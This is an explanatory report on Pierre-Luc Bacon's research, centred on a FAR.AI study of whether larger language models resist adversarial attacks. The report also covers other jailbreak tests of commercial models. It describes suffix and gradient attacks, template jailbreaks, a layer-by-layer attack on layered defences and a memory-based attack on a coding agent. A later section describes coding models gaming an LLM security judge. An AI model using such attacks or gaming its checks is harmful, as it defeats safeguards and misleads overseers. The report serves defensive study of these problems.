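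When the real reward is far away, designers often add smaller rewards along the way and penalties for unwanted behaviour, and then have to decide how much each should count. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested how hard it is to choose these weights. Roy and Girgis did the work as interns at Ubisoft La Forge, the video game company's research group, which wanted characters that behave as designers intend.

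A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The experimenters tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that met both and still did well at the task, but none of the 343 combinations achieved this with all three.

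They proposed that the designer state each requirement as a limit on how often something happens, and let the algorithm find the penalties. The character then maximises

R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − …

where R is the reward, each C is 1 when the character does the unwanted thing and 0 otherwise, and each λ is a penalty that changes during training. If the limit for lava is 1% of the time and the character spends 5% there, its penalty rises in proportion to the extra 4%. Once it stays below 1%, the penalty falls again, and the character can concentrate on the goal.

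With five requirements at once, the character met all of them by giving up on the goal. When the experimenters also required it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, it met every requirement. The method also worked with four requirements in a larger world with buildings and uneven ground, after up to 50 million steps of training.

This is an improvement for designers who can write a test for each unwanted behaviour. Standing in lava is easy to test for, but natural-looking movement isn't, and learning from human demonstrations or preferences may suit such cases better. The limits also apply only on average. One visit to the lava in a hundred is fine in a game, but a similar rate of serious accidents would be unacceptable in a factory. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, a newer paper on Mila's profile, addresses this by having the agent optimise its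 average result over the worst outcomes instead of over all of them.

### Refrigerants, drugs and buildings

CIFAR describes Bacon as applying his methods to health, environmental sustainability and drug design. The refrigerant work is one example, and it shows how hard it is to avoid choosing weights. Most refrigerants in air conditioners are strong greenhouse gases, and only about 300 refrigerants are known, too few to train a model on directly. In *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models*, Goldszal, Calanzone and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 37 million molecules written as text, then used reinforcement learning to steer it towards good refrigerants. The reward combined predictions of properties such as flammability and warming potential with the physics of a cooling cycle.

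That reward was a weighted sum, with 40% of the weight on cooling performance, 40% on the temperature above which the substance can't be liquefied, and the rest on size, warming potential and flammability. Goldszal and colleagues found the weights by searching, the procedure Roy and colleagues had criticised, and applied firm limits only afterwards, as a filter.

Of 1,024,000 generated molecules, 894 passed. The first 65,536 had already produced 786 of these, so increasing the number of attempts nearly sixteenfold added only 108. About a fifth of the molecules were not PFAS, the persistent fluorine compounds that regulators want to phase out, although this was not part of the reward. One candidate had a predicted efficiency of 6.71, against 7.39 for R-410A, a common refrigerant. The molecules are suggestions for chemists to check, since no laboratory had tested any of them and some contained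 tight three-atom rings that are known to be unstable.

Diego Calanzone, Pierluca D'Oro and Bacon took a different approach to weighting molecular properties in drug design. Their system, Mol-MoE, lets a chemist set the balance between properties after training and change it without retraining.

Buildings are a more direct test of long-horizon control, because heating a room now affects its temperature and the energy bill for hours. *Building2Building*, another recent paper on Mila's profile of Bacon, introduces a large set of simulated buildings in which agents control heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The buildings differ in sensors, controls and layout, so researchers can test whether an agent trained in one can control another.

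## Does scale make language models robust? The study with FAR.AI

People often try to fool language models. A spammer may add a few odd words to an email so that a filter lets it through. Someone who wants help with a crime may write a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly on inputs designed to make it fail. Bacon worked with FAR.AI to study whether language models gain this ability simply by getting larger.

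### How Bacon came to the project

FAR.AI is an AI safety research nonprofit that began in Berkeley, California, in 2022. Its researchers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and the organization runs conferences for scientists and policymakers. According to FAR.AI's *News* page, funders committed more than $30 million to it in 2025.

Bacon's most likely connection to FAR.AI is Nikolaus (Niki) Howe, the first author of both this study and Myriad, the 2022 set of control problems. The evidence for this connection is the papers they wrote together. FAR.AI's *Niki Howe* page describes Howe as a doctoral candidate at Mila and Université de Montréal who studies scale and robustness at FAR.AI. Bacon may well have supervised Howe's doctorate, but the page doesn't name a supervisor.

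The study has two main versions. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024) lists Howe's affiliations as FAR.AI, Mila and the university, and Bacon's as only Mila and the university. According to the list of contributions in the second version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025), Howe started the project in June 2023, built the training procedures and led the writing, while Bacon "provided guidance throughout the duration of the project". Adam Gleave of FAR.AI also gave guidance and often led the group's meetings.

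### Would robustness come by itself?

There was some reason to expect larger models to be more robust without special effort. Language models had improved at most tasks as developers added data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Image classifiers had also become harder to fool when researchers made them deeper or wider, or trained them on more unlabelled data. In the October 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) pointed out that more computing power and data had eventually solved some problems that had resisted a decade of research.

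The opposing view was that models need specific defences to become robust. Researchers had written thousands of papers on fooling machine learning models without solving the problem, and some had found that the robustness of image classifiers improved too slowly with scale. Superhuman Go programs still lost to certain unusual strategies. One group had found larger language models harder to attack, while another had found that some attacks worked better on them. For Gleave, the practical question was whether simple jailbreaks would still work on the first models able to cause serious large-scale harm.

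### How the study worked

People can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so Howe and colleagues mostly studied classifiers, which choose between two labels and are either right or wrong. The four tasks in 2024 were to spot spam, judge whether a film review was positive, check whether two strings matched and compare the lengths of two words. The researchers later added two more tasks, one of which was to tell harmful responses from harmless ones, as a chatbot's output filter would.

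The attacker could only add text, usually ten tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end. The simpler attack tried random tokens until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. The stronger one used the network's gradients to improve the added text step by step. The attack success rate is the share of correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. If a filter labels 950 of 1,000 emails correctly and the attack changes 190 of those correct labels, the rate is 20%.

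To isolate the effect of size, the researchers used Pythia, a family of models all trained on the same data by the same procedure. As classifiers, these models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The 2025 paper added models from a second family, Qwen2.5.

### Size alone helped little

Without any defence, larger models tended to be harder to fool, but the effect was weak and unreliable. According to Gleave, the attack success rate on the spam task fell from about 90% to about 10%, but only as the models grew roughly a thousandfold. Other tasks showed a much weaker trend, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones.

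Chance affected robustness at least as much as size did. When the researchers started from a slightly earlier saved copy of the same model, its robustness could change as much as it would with a tenfold change in size. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's July 2024 post about the first results, suggests an explanation. Training can arrive at many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, but only some of them withstand attack, and a model's size has little to do with whether it reaches one of those.

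### Adversarial training helped much more

In adversarial training, the researchers attacked a model, added the attacked examples with correct labels to its training data, retrained it and repeated the process. In the 2025 paper, five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. In the 2024 paper, a small model with this training was more robust than a large one without it.

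Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall, because each round used more. In one comparison, eight rounds on a model with 17.6 million parameters gave better robustness than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and used slightly less compute. The larger model is a better choice when attacked examples are scarce, such as when people have to write them by hand.

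Developers can't train models on attacks that nobody has invented yet, so Howe and colleagues also tested models on attacks that weren't in their training. They trained some models only against attacks that add text to the end of a prompt. When the added text instead appeared 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust.

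### Attackers also gain from compute

An attacker who uses more compute succeeds more often, and the improvement is predictable. If p is the attack success rate, log(p/(1 − p)) rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the compute used. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of success by four, an attack that works 10% of the time would work 31% of the time with ten times the compute and 64% with a hundred times.

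To compare the two sides, the researchers worked out how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender does more adversarial training. The relationship has roughly this form:

attack compute ∝ (defence compute)ˢ

For every model, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, a defender would have to use four times as much compute to make the attacker use twice as much. For a model of fixed size, attackers therefore gain an advantage if both sides keep doubling their compute.

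However, the whole curve moved in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continues, very large models will eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters and a single method of defence.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The first version of the study was a workshop paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the second appeared at the main conference a year later, according to ML Anthology's *Howe, Nikolaus H. R* page. In both, the authors concluded that size alone is not a dependable defence. In 2024 they wrote that larger models responded "substantially better" to adversarial training, but in 2025 they found that large and small models benefited about equally, so a large model kept any advantage it started with without extending it.

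Between the 2024 and 2025 papers, they reversed their conclusion about how model size affects transfer from training against random tokens to resisting the stronger attack. In 2024, attack success rates fell below 25% after four rounds for models with more than 100 million parameters, but stayed near 70% for smaller ones even after ten. In 2025, the small models gained more, with rates falling from above 95% to below 75%. The difference may be partly because they emphasised the final level of robustness in the first paper and the improvement in the second. They suspect that simple tricks are enough to bring a rate down from nearly 100%, but that getting well below 50% takes more sophisticated ones.

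Their view of the balance between attackers and defenders also changed. In October 2024, Gleave said that doubling adversarial training doubled the compute an attack needed, although defenders had to use orders of magnitude more compute than attackers. He thought the balance strongly favoured attackers and changed little with model size. In the final paper, the outlook for defenders is worse at a fixed model size, where doubling the training less than doubles the compute an attack needs, but better than Gleave had described as models grow.

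### Do the results hold for chat models and agents?

Howe and colleagues got similar results in initial tests of Qwen2.5 models that write free text, but they wanted a wider range of models tested. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Between the Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed rose about twentyfold for a gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for an attack that uses ready-made templates. Much of the twentyfold rise occurs because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and takes about 14 times as much compute to run. Within ten attempts, the templates still worked on 94% of requests to the larger model, compared with 99% for the smaller.

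How developers trained a model could matter more than its size. Against the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the templates succeeded on 50% of requests after one stage of training and on 90% after a later stage. Extra safety training made a Qwen3 model somewhat more resistant to two attacks but raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36% to 67%.

There is less evidence about agents, which act through tools as well as answering questions. In September 2026, FAR.AI tested the coding agent Qoder with an attack that used the agent's memory of a project, and the attack succeeded on 27 of 30 malicious requests. A test of one agent can't show whether size helps. But agents take in text from many places, and the classifiers in the 2025 study failed when attackers moved their text from the end of a prompt to the beginning.

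### The July 2026 safeguard tests

FAR.AI's tests of four leading commercial models suggest that safeguards explain much of the difference in how easily the models can be jailbroken. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts, all seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons. They estimate that finding a universal jailbreak through random search would cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

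They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs and monitors that read its reasoning.

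The tests didn't compare models by size, so they can't answer the question Howe and colleagues asked, but they do show that a newer model isn't always more robust. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for its predecessor, Grok 4.3, although the ten that experts had found in biology no longer worked. For an earlier period, FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had stronger safeguards than older models such as o3.

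Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to their target, including the gradient attack from the earlier study. In 2025, FAR.AI researchers attacked a layered defence one layer at a time and succeeded in 71% of test scenarios, whereas conventional attacks on it had never worked. A patient attacker might therefore do much better against the two models that held up than the $14,000 figure suggests.

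Newer models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of AI models, lists two from November 2026. A single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made fifty would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and 95% against the second.

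### Models that exploit their judges

The July 2024 post gives another reason to study robustness. Developers often train one model to get high scores from another, and the first may learn to exploit the second's mistakes. Bacon later worked on a version of this problem in which a coding model revises its program until it passes an automatic security check. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, including Bacon, 2026) compares several such checks over five rounds of revision, then measures the real result with tests withheld from both the model and the checks.

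When a language model judged the source code, the share of programs it called secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the share that passed the hidden tests for security and correct function didn't rise. The paper's own system, FALCON, attacks the program, runs it and judges what happens. With FALCON, the share that passed the hidden tests rose from 61% to 87%. Judging behaviour is easier than judging code. GPT-5.2 judged 88% of the recorded runs correctly, but only 61% of the source code. FALCON can still miss a flaw that none of its attacks triggers.

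Mila's profile of Bacon also lists *Generative Meta-Models are Adversarial Classifiers*, which tests a way to detect adversarial prompts from unusual activity inside the network. The detector doesn't need training on labelled attacks, so it might avoid some of adversarial training's trouble with unfamiliar ones.

### Statements about AI risk

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Nikolaus Howe* page, Howe sees a meaningful chance of artificial general intelligence within 50 years and warns that it could lead to the extinction of all life on Earth. Howe believes that many of the greatest dangers come from the way reinforcement learning, Bacon's field, turns models into agents, and therefore focuses on its safety.

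The 2025 paper also warns in its impact statement that a sufficiently powerful jailbroken model could have catastrophic consequences "in the wrong hands" or outside human control. Bacon is one of the paper's eight authors, and Howe led the writing. FAR.AI's *Pierre-Luc Bacon* page lists only the 2024 paper, and neither that page nor his Mila profile includes a statement of his own about AI risk. His part in the study doesn't show whether he shares Howe's concerns.
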